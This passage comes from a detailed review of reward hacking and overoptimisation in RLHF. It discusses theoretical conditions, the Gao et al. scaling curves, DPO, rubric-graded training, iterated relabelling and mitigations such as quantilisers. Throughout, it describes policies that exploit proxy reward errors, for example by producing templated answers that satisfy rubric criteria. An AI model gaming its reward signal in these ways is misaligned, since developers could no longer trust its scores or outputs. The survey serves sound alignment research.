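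Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every best feasible state. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum in the starting state, and that every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then makes things worse than they were at the start, which is close to what Laidlaw and colleagues mean by reward hacking. In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds for the person who starts with 3 of each but not for the one who starts with 2.

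Neither condition requires the final state to be unfamiliar. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications by flooding journals with variations of the same paper. Academics have read many insignificant papers and already have opinions about them. If anything, Actual Balance presupposes that preferences still apply in the final state, because it requires a judgement that this state is worse than the present one. It doesn't require a ranking of all states, though, so someone who shares Steiner's view that preferences are under-defined could accept it wherever all reasonable models agree that the final state is worse.

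Unfamiliarity matters more to how large the loss can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's arbitrarily large losses require an omitted feature that can fall very far, in practice probably below anything people have experienced. A loss of ordinary size can occur when the feature falls only to a familiar minimum. These results also concern only where optimisation ends up. As Neth acknowledges, they don't show how soon the loss begins, and a developer who stops early may never reach it.

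### The angle between two rewards

The person who starts with 3 of each could raise happiness to about 3.58 without giving up any beauty, because some of the budget is unspent. Total utility would rise from 6 to about 6.6 and begin to fall only once more happiness required giving up beauty. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, find the same pattern in simple decision problems, such as an agent crossing a grid one square at a time.

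A policy in such a problem determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Karwowski and colleagues treat these frequencies as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's expected reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how different the two are. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

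Optimisation first moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle θ between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, much as in Garrabrant's example of the circle. Suppose the slide makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, on the opposite side from the true reward. The true reward then falls if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees. Since φ grows from one face to the next, a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

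This leads to a rule for stopping early. A developer who knows that θ is at most 30 degrees should stop once a step gains less than half as much proxy reward as an equally long step directly along the proxy's direction. For other upper limits on θ, the fraction is the sine of the limit. As long as the limit is correct, the true reward never falls.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this early-stopping rule on 30,400 combinations of randomly generated environments and rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. With it, the true reward never fell. But the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the permitted angle would start to fall. The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how they generated the rewards, and doesn't estimate how often the proxies people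 actually choose will fail.

They also derive a limit on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for the true reward. If both rewards have a length of 1, the regret after stopping early is at most the diameter of the solid minus cos θ times the distance the policy has moved. Moving further from the starting policy lowers this limit, because movement in roughly the right direction is progress.

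In these experiments, the starting policy acts at random, so it already has some chance of reaching every state that the final policy visits. Optimisation changes only how often the agent visits each state, and the proxy misjudges each state by the same amount throughout. The true reward falls because the range of available policies is limited and the proxy points in a slightly wrong direction. A defender of the claim could reply that endlessly repeating a familiar event makes for an unfamiliar life, which may be true of people, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on it.

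### How much a developer needs to know

*Take Goodhart Seriously* is pessimistic about telling harmless gaps from dangerous ones, and the reward model that overrates a few outputs by 1,000 points seems to support that view. A developer who compared the model's scores with human judgements of a million outputs would almost certainly find no error.

But a developer does not need a full mathematical description of the gap. In Karwowski and colleagues' setting, an upper limit on the angle is enough to stop safely. In Laidlaw and colleagues', a correlation together with a limit on chi-squared divergence can guarantee an improvement. A developer could estimate both the angle and the correlation by having experts judge a sample of cases. The pessimism is better founded for strong optimisation, because these guarantees soon stop applying, but that only limits what anyone can prove. As the interview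 example showed, a proxy can keep working long after its guarantee has stopped applying.

A mistaken estimate of the correlation also matters more the further a policy is from the base policy. The developer who found no errors in a million outputs would estimate the correlation as 1, when it is really 0.99995. For the policy that moved 1 per cent of its probability to the overrated outputs, the bound would then guarantee a gain of 10 points when the real gain is zero. For best-of-100, which has a chi-squared divergence of 49, the same mistake would change the guarantee by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

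## What do the measured overoptimisation curves show?

The theorems don't establish how soon a real reward model stops being a useful guide. To find out, researchers have to optimise against one well past that point while measuring the target. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judges by using a gold reward model in their place, and several later experiments copy or adapt their design.

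### How the experiment worked

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score in each pair counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

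The proxies were deliberately smaller than the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reused the design, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, so the gold model should be too complex for the proxies to capture.

The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so they contained no random noise. Any error in a proxy came from what it had failed to learn. Gao and colleagues rescaled the gold scores so that they had a variance of 1 and the reference policy averaged 0.

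### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the rise and fall of the gold score, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. One formula fits best-of-n and another fits reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

They fitted the coefficients α and β separately for each method.

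The square root is a natural choice because the proxy score should rise roughly in a straight line with d. Moving the average of a bell curve by s standard deviations takes at least s²/2 nats, so a normally distributed score can rise by at most √2 · d, or about 1.4d, standard deviations. Best-of-n comes close to that limit, with an average top score of about 1.3d for any n between 10 and 10,000.

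Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The peak is therefore at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and its height is β times that distance. With invented coefficients, the two curves look like this:

| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
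|---|---|---|
| Peak | d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats | d = 4.5, or 20 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Gold score returns to 0 | d = 5, or 25 nats | d = 12.2, or 148 nats |

The coefficients mean different things in the two formulas. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at almost 3,000 nats.

In the best-of-n example, the peak at 6.25 nats corresponds to an n of about 1,400. The gold score declines slowly beyond it. At n = 60,000, more than forty times as many samples, the score is still 1.16, less than a tenth of a standard deviation below the peak. But the peak's location is very sensitive to β. Raising β to 0.3 would move the peak to n = 43, and lowering β to 0.1 would move it to about 200 billion, far more samples than anyone would take, so an experiment that finds no decline may have stopped before the peak.

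Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results accurately, which is better evidence than a good fit to known data, although a sixtyfold increase in n increases d by only about 30 per cent. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

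### What the coefficients stand for

In the regressional model, the target rises linearly with the proxy, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. Well-behaved noise can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as answers leave the reward model's training distribution.

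Suppose the proxy in the best-of-n example gains 1.4 points for each unit of d. At the peak, the proxy score is 3.5 and the gold score is 1.25. The difference in slopes accounts for 1 point of the 2.25-point shortfall, and β accounts for the other 1.25.

The shape of the best-of-n curve somewhat supports this interpretation. With these coefficients, the formula is the earlier bent relation, x − 0.2x², with d in place of x. Since the top proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, a target that bends smoothly away from the proxy would produce much the same curve. A sudden change of regime should produce a sharper drop, but averaging over many prompts could hide sharp drops on individual ones.

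Interpreting α as a measure of regressional Goodhart has several problems. Gao and colleagues say that causal Goodhart would look much the same in their experiments, so α may combine the two. They also found that a straight line fit the best-of-n proxy scores poorly, which leaves the difference in slopes poorly defined. In the formula for reinforcement learning, α also depends on the unit used for KL divergence. Switching from nats to bits changes log d by a constant, which adds a multiple of β to α. This changes the supposed division between regressional and extremal failure without changing the curve.

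β can show that the relation bends, but not why. Gao and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the proxy ignores features that matter. Heavy-tailed errors, or errors that depend on the target, could also lower the gold score. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to examine the answers and measure how unusual they were, because the fitted curves don't contain that information.

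Best-of-n takes its answers from the same policy that wrote the training answers. The 90,000 training comparisons contained up to 180,000 answers. If we ranked each one against everything the policy might have written for the same prompt, about 130 would be in the top 1 in 1,400, and about 3 in the top 1 in 60,000. So high-scoring answers like those around the peak in the example are rare in the training data but not absent. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the training data, because it can produce text that the reference policy would practically never write.

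### What moves the peak

With both methods, β fell smoothly as reward models got larger. The training comparisons and the starting policy were the same for all of them, so best-of-n at a given d applied the same amount of selection to the same pool of answers for every proxy. The larger proxies were still less prone to overoptimisation. Distance from the training data can't fully explain that difference, and how well a proxy extrapolates also matters.

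More training data helped too, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether the accuracy came from the proxy's size or its training data. They found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000. If it holds, accuracy on ordinary answers predicts which proxies will do better under a given amount of optimisation, and distance explains only why each proxy gets worse as optimisation increases.

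The size of the policy made little difference to overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. At least for these models, this counts against the idea that more capable policies are better at finding a proxy's weaknesses, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

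Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At the same KL divergence, policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score, even though those trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In that comparison, KL divergence from the reference policy predicted the gold score better than the proxy score did. Between reinforcement learning and best-of-n, however, the proxy score was the better guide. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL, so the curves for the two methods looked far more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL divergence. They still differed, since reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher gold score. KL divergence is therefore a better guide within one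 method than between the two.

### How far more data can take a policy

In the closest recent replication, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used much newer models, with 70 billion parameters for the gold model and between 0.6 and 4 billion for the proxies. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy, for n up to 8,192.

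The peak rose linearly with √log M. This growth is very slow, since multiplying the data by 500 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula explained 99 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy, but a formula using log M did almost as well, and Aouad and colleagues could tell the two apart only with the larger proxies. The same trend appeared when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

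Their theory gives a reason for the slow growth. Suppose that K is the KL divergence, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true rewards. Then the gain over the reference policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

If p were 1 per cent, 600 comparisons could support about 2.6 nats of optimisation, the amount in best-of-34. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit would be 8.7 nats, or about best-of-16,000. Optimisation beyond the limit can't raise the bound.

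The theory assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of any other, so comparisons provide information only about the answers they contain. This is why the proxy's familiarity with an answer matters so much in the theory. But the theory predicts only a ceiling. An answer that nobody compared has the same expected quality as an average one, so choosing it forgoes an improvement but is no worse than following the reference policy. The gold score can fall below the reference policy's level only if the proxy generalises wrongly from old answers to new ones. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, sometimes correctly and sometimes not.

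The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of a wider training range. Aouad and colleagues added 300 comparisons with each new prompt, so the number of comparisons grew with the range.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a policy on comparisons without first building a reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimisation (DPO), do this by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The trained policy has an implicit reward for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy.

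Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of a gold reward model, they had GPT-4 compare each summary with one written by a person. The policy's win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With loose constraints, the best results came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

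Policy size mattered a great deal here. The smallest policy overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. This need not contradict what Gao and colleagues found, because in direct alignment the policy is also the implicit reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, which helped in the original experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the reference policy gives a preferred answer and a rejected answer a probability of 40 per cent each, leaving 20 per cent for answers that nobody compared. Training could move these figures to 64, 16 and 20 per cent, or to 8, 2 and 90 per cent. In both cases, the preferred answer becomes four times as likely as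 the rejected one, so the objective treats the two policies as equally good. But 90 per cent of the second policy's answers are ones about which the data contain no information.

In a small artificial problem with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the sequences in the comparison became less likely. This is more direct evidence of movement away from the data than a fitted curve is. But it doesn't show that this movement made the summaries worse. The summaries at first improved as the preferred answers became less probable, and worsened only later, so some movement away from the data seems to have helped.

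Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to their results, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. It fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n. *RePO* (2025) fitted the same formula to a direct method that uses no reference policy. Its horizontal axis was the average gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers, which measures how strongly training has separated them, rather than the square root of KL divergence. The fit was again good. Since the formula works with a quantity that isn't a distance from a reference policy, a good fit is weak evidence that distance causes the decline.

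### Rubrics in place of reward models

The newest of these curves comes from *Rubric Dropout*, where the proxy was a cheap language model grading answers against fixed lists of criteria, rather than a trained reward model. To estimate the true score, a stronger model from another company graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 training steps. On the health questions, the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points as the true score fell from its peak. The true score fell for policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on both the health and the science questions.

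The cheap judge had not learned from comparisons between answers like these, so there is no obvious training distribution for the policy to leave. The researchers point instead to criteria that recur from prompt to prompt, such as "well-organized". A policy can satisfy that one by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. Late in training, the policy's answers had become less varied and more like templates. Each such answer might look ordinary, but the policy produced them unusually often.

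Removing a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step made the decline smaller in most runs and had little effect on the peak. For the largest policy on science questions, removing about half of the criteria reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. The criteria and the judge were otherwise the same, so part of the damage came from rewarding the same criteria at every step. A policy exploiting predictable shortcuts would explain this as well as distance from familiar answers would.

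The stronger judge is also a language model and could have its own faults. A constant bias would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the other curve rose. The researchers acknowledge that a bias that changed with the policy could do so.

### What happens with human labels

A riddle from the original experiments shows how much a gold model's scores can differ from a human's judgement. Gao and colleagues used the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and recorded which answer a small proxy chose from increasingly large samples. From 10 samples it chose "A sponge". From 100 it chose a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. From 30,000 it chose an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

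By the gold score, choosing from 30,000 samples was better than choosing from 10, but anyone who knows the riddle would disagree. One prompt proves little about the averages, but it illustrates the gap between labels and human intent, which these experiments leave out. Gao and colleagues also warn that different reward models tend to be correlated, so the results might not carry over to real human preferences. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same answer, that answer counts as a success in the experiment. A gold model also can't reveal cases where people would be unsure what to prefer, though none of the riddle's answers is such a case.

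The decline also appears in curves based on human labels, so it isn't an artefact of gold models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people's preference for the optimised summaries rose and then fell. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports the same pattern for general instructions, where crowdworkers labelled the training comparisons and judged the results.

*AlpacaFarm* also repeated the test with a pool of 13 simulated annotators, with random errors added, and separately with GPT-4 using a single fixed prompt. The pool reproduced the rise and fall, but there was no decline with single-prompt GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human labellers slightly more often than another human did, so the simplest explanation for the missing decline is that GPT-4 was more consistent. Human labels disagreed with the human majority vote 35 per cent of the time, while GPT-4's labels disagreed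 with its own majority vote only 10 per cent of the time. In a further test, random errors alone seemed enough to bring the decline back.

This seems to favour noisy labels over unfamiliar answers as the explanation. But noise can't be necessary, because the gold score also fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, whose labels contained no random noise. The results are compatible if noisy labels make a proxy less accurate, much as having fewer comparisons would, and so make the peak come earlier. A small change in β can move the peak from a few dozen samples to billions, so the runs with GPT-4, which went up to best-of-1,024, may have ended before reaching their peak.

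The more recent experiments used models as judges. Aouad and colleagues, who ran some of these experiments, name human preferences as a subject for future work. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studied repeated rounds of labelling and training, also relied on a gold model.

### Measuring how unusual the answers are

A more direct test than KL divergence would measure how unusual each answer is to the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* did this with a reward model designed to compress each answer into a short list of numbers and trained to discard whatever doesn't help predict preferences. The researchers then calculated how far each answer's numbers lay from those of the reference policy's answers, allowing for how much the reference answers normally vary. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as hacked were outliers by this measure.

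They also tried penalising this distance when training Llama 2. On helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with the penalty in 28 per cent of comparisons and answers from the model trained without it in 24 per cent, with the rest tied. On harmlessness, the figures were 39 and 16 per cent. Penalising this distance also worked better than penalising KL divergence, by 57 per cent to 13 on helpfulness and by 30 to 24 on harmlessness. These improvements are some evidence that distance contributes to the failures rather than merely accompanying them.

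However, the researchers did not find the same outliers in the internal representation of a standard reward model. The hacked answers stood out only after training had removed much of the information unrelated to preferences. This may mean that most unusual features of an answer are harmless, and that a useful measure of distance has to ignore them. It also means that this measure depends on what the reward model has learned about people's preferences, so it could miss an unusual feature that the labelled comparisons never showed to matter.

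## Does closing the gap between training data and optimised outputs remove the failure?

Penalising unusual answers, as in the Llama 2 experiments, tests for a cause more directly than fitting a curve does. If a proxy fails because optimised outputs are unlike its training data, closing that gap should remove the failure. A developer can either change the data to match what the policy now writes or keep the policy near what the data already covers. Changing the data is the better test because the developer can keep optimising as hard as before. Keeping the policy near the data usually means optimising less, and nearly every explanation of proxy failure predicts less harm from less optimisation.

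### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to make better use of existing ones. They attribute overoptimisation to covariate shift combined with misspecification, where misspecification means that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. Both conditions matter, because with enough comparisons a reward model that could represent the true preferences would learn them, and changes in the policy's outputs would then matter much less. A misspecified model can't match preferences exactly on all answers, and training favours accuracy on those that are common in the data. Once the policy writes different answers, different parameters would work better, but adding more data from the old policy will not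 produce them.

The earlier bent relation, where the target is x − 0.2x², shows how this works. Suppose the reward model can only be a straight line. On ordinary cases, the best line has a slope of 1, so a policy that follows it raises x without end. If the policy's outputs follow the same bell curve but centred on μ, the best line for them has a slope of

$$1 - 0.4\mu$$

The slope is 0.6 when μ is 1, 0.2 when μ is 2, and zero when μ is 2.5. The average target is also highest at 2.5, so a policy that always followed a freshly fitted line would stop at the maximum. The line would still mispredict the target at most values of x.

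Ackermann and colleagues fit the reward model to the new outputs without new labels, by a method called importance weighting. Each comparison between answers A and B counts in proportion to how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write that pair:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

With unlimited data, training on the old comparisons with these weights gives the same result as training on comparisons from the new policy.

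With limited data, a few comparisons soon receive nearly all the weight. In the bent example, moving μ to 2.5 takes only about 3 nats, but it reduces the effective number of single observations by a factor of about 500. For pairs, that factor is squared, to about 270,000. Ackermann and colleagues trained on 278,496 comparisons, so a shift of this size would leave them with an effective sample of about one. Optimised language models often move much further than 3 nats.

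Ackermann and colleagues' clearest result comes from a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point in a square. The true reward is a wavy surface over the square, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, too small to fit that surface. With ordinary training, the true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved to places where the reward model ranked points badly. When they instead retrained the reward model with full importance weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds. This is good evidence that a mismatch can cause the failure and that correcting the mismatch can remove it. However, the original samples covered most of the square, so there were comparisons to reweight wherever the policy went.

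They also applied the method to language models, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 answers. When a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, a gold model rated its summary above the reference summary 62.9 per cent of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6 per cent with two retrainings, averaged over three random seeds. In single runs with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 64.9 to 79.8 per cent, while two smaller models gained only about three percentage points each on chatbot questions.

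### What produced the improvement

The method changes more than the weights. An ordinary KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy throughout training. Ackermann and colleagues instead measure the distance from the policy as it stood at the start of the current stage, so it can move further in total. They also reset the part of the algorithm that predicts future scores. To separate these effects, they ran an ablation, a comparison in which they used some of the changes without the others:

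| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| With the reset only | 60.0% |
| With the moving KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

The full method gained 12.1 points. The moving reference with the original reward model gained 7.9, about two thirds of that. This change does nothing to close the gap between training data and optimised outputs. It lets the policy move further from the labelled answers while the same reward model scores its summaries. If distance had been causing the failure, the summaries should have got worse, but they improved. This suggests that the ordinary penalty had stopped the policy before it reached its peak. Weakening that penalty also raised the gold score, though not to the level of the full method.

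Chance could account for part of the remaining 4.2 points. Each figure in the ablation comes from a single run, and the baseline's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the three seeds in the main comparison. The baseline also scores 64.4 per cent in the table comparing weight settings, 4.8 points higher than in the ablation. Runs that share a starting policy and a set of comparisons should differ less than independent ones, but measuring how much less would require repeated runs.

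There is also reason to doubt that reweighting produced those points. To stop a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's at 10, then raised it to the power of 0.001. No comparison could therefore count for more than 1.002 times as much as one that both policies were equally likely to write. A pair that the new policy was a million times less likely to write still had about 98.6 per cent of full weight. They argue that the small exponent is justified because an answer's probability is a product over about a hundred tokens, so the exponent roughly averages the ratio per token. This is a sensible way to keep the method stable, but it barely changed the reward model's training problem.

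If reweighting was responsible, stronger weights should have had a larger effect, at least until they became unstable. In single runs with one retraining, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of about 74, 70, 74 and 72 per cent. All of them beat the baseline, but there is no trend. Replacing the reward model partway through may also help in itself, because a policy that has learned to exploit one network's errors is then scored by a network with somewhat different errors. The ablation doesn't test this, because it has no version that retrains the reward model with equal weights.

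The language-model results are weak evidence either way about whether the mismatch caused the failure, because the correction was so slight. The win rate for a 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 47.3 to 75.4 per cent, which makes a real repair more plausible, but Ackermann and colleagues ran the ablation only on the smallest model.

### Collecting new comparisons

A developer who can afford new labels doesn't need importance weights. The gain proportional to log k that Gao and colleagues predicted for k rounds of relabelling comes from dividing the total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) into k equal parts. If each round follows their formula for reinforcement learning, the rounds add up to

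$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the gain from relabelling. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 1 and β = 0.4), four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to about 4.3.

This calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same. The regressional part of the failure therefore stays the same by assumption, and Gao and colleagues did not measure it. If a developer keeps the old comparisons, each new reward model learns from more data, which could also reduce ordinary noise. The same assumptions make the prediction very optimistic for large distances. After k rounds, a policy that reached the peak of each round would have moved k times as far and scored k times as high as after one round, so its score would be 7.2 after four rounds and 72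 after forty. Gao and colleagues accept that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy. The main proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, and in each round a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most versions of the method the improvement slowed after the third, contrary to the assumption of constant coefficients. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every data strategy the researchers tried.

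One version of the experiment separates the effect of new data from that of more data. It trained each reward model only on the latest round's comparisons, so the fourth-round model learned from the same number of comparisons as the first-round model. Both rounds started from the same reference policy. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score collapsed below zero, while the fourth-round policy's score stayed positive. Only the source of the comparisons had changed, so this is stronger evidence for the mismatch than the reweighting results, although this version used four seeds and the others used eight. Training on comparisons from all rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats, so the amount of data matters too.

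The researchers also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, putting both on the same scale. The distributions grew closer as the policy came to resemble the one that had produced the latest comparison data. They separated again as the policy moved past that point, most rapidly in the first round. This is the expected result if a reward model works best near its training data. It also explains why some overoptimisation can survive any number of rounds, since each round of optimisation opens a new gap between the training data and the policy's outputs.

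Those results come from resetting the policy to the reference policy at the start of every round. The equation describes a policy that continues from where the previous round ended, which was the worst approach in the experiment. After such a policy had overoptimised in the second round, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model had fresh comparisons. By then its answers had lost much of their variety, which left less for a better reward model to select from. Shorter rounds, which the equation assumes, might have avoided the problem. But the result shows that improving the proxy doesn't necessarily correct a policy that has already exploited it.

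Because a gold model can label any answer, these experiments may also overstate how long relabelling would go on working with people.

### A reward model that follows the policy

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tries to keep the reward model up to date during training without new labels. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states for each answer being scored. An added attention layer picks out relevant information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as preferred and rejected, and trains only the added layer and the final scoring layer on these pairs. A second training objective spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt.

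R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 30.2 to 38.2 per cent. It also raised a smaller model's win rate on summaries from 75.3 to 81.6 per cent. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, raised the AlpacaEval rate to just 31.8 per cent and lowered the summary rate to 66.9 per cent. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4 per cent on AlpacaEval, below the original method. The hidden states therefore seem to provide useful information.

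It is less clear that R2M works by closing the gap. The training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if it overrates long answers, the longest answer may well become the "preferred" one and reinforce the mistake. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also rose from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent. The test comparisons did not come from the changing policy, which suggests that R2M improved the reward model in general and not only on unfamiliar outputs. The paper's theorem suggests the same. It limits the reward model's error to at most the sum of two terms, one of which grows with the shift in the policy's outputs. R2M reduces only the other term.

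The policies trained with R2M also moved further from the reference policy than ordinary ones, but still received better ratings. This again counts against treating distance as harmful in itself, although a better reward model would let a policy move further before its true score peaked.

### Capping the change in the policy

A developer can leave the reward model alone and restrict the policy. The simplest restriction to analyse is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks the outputs of a base policy by their proxy scores and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q at 1 per cent, it never makes an output more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy. Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

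$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c(y)] \leq \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(y)]$$

If one in a million of the base policy's outputs causes a disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's outputs will. This limit holds however badly the proxy misjudges those outputs, and whether its errors have light or heavy tails.

Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely. For the same guarantee, the quantiliser scores slightly higher on the proxy. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, an output from the top 1 per cent averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.5. But the guarantee only limits the policy's average harm, so the target can still fall as selection gets stronger. When n is large, the guarantee offers very little protection.

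The guarantee also depends on the base policy being fairly safe, and it weakens quickly when an AI system takes many steps. If the system picks from the top 10 per cent at each of ten steps, the limit on expected harm is 10 billion times that of the base policy. Picking once among complete plans would keep the limit at 10 times, but would require the system to rank whole plans in advance.

A KL penalty, or the chi-squared penalty suggested by the work of Laidlaw and colleagues, is a softer restriction. The difference matters most for rare outputs. A quantiliser with q at 1 per cent is about 4.6 nats from its base policy and has a chi-squared divergence of 99. The following table applies each measure as a limit at that level to a group of outputs that the base policy produces once in 10 billion times:

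| Limit on the policy | Highest probability the group can have |
|---|---|
| No output more than 100 times as likely as before | 1 in 100 million |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | About 22% |

If the reward model overrates these outputs, the cap on each output is the safest limit and the KL limit offers almost no protection. But if the outputs are correct proofs of a theorem that the base policy would hardly ever prove, the cap makes success practically impossible, while the KL limit allows it about a fifth of the time. None of these limits depends on whether a rare output is good, so tightening them excludes good outputs as well as bad ones.

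*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method meant to exclude only unfamiliar choices. During training, the method lowers the estimated value of any next token that the policy behind the training data would not have chosen. The paper proves that the resulting policies make only choices that the earlier policy would have made, so the reward model doesn't have to score answers containing unfamiliar ones.

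Language models give every token some probability, so whether a token counts as supported depends on the threshold the developer sets. A high threshold would rule out a correct answer that uses an unusual term, while a low one would admit many strange answers. Restricting a policy to supported actions also doesn't limit how often it repeats one, so it could still drift into templates, as in the rubric experiments.

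### Penalising disagreement between reward models

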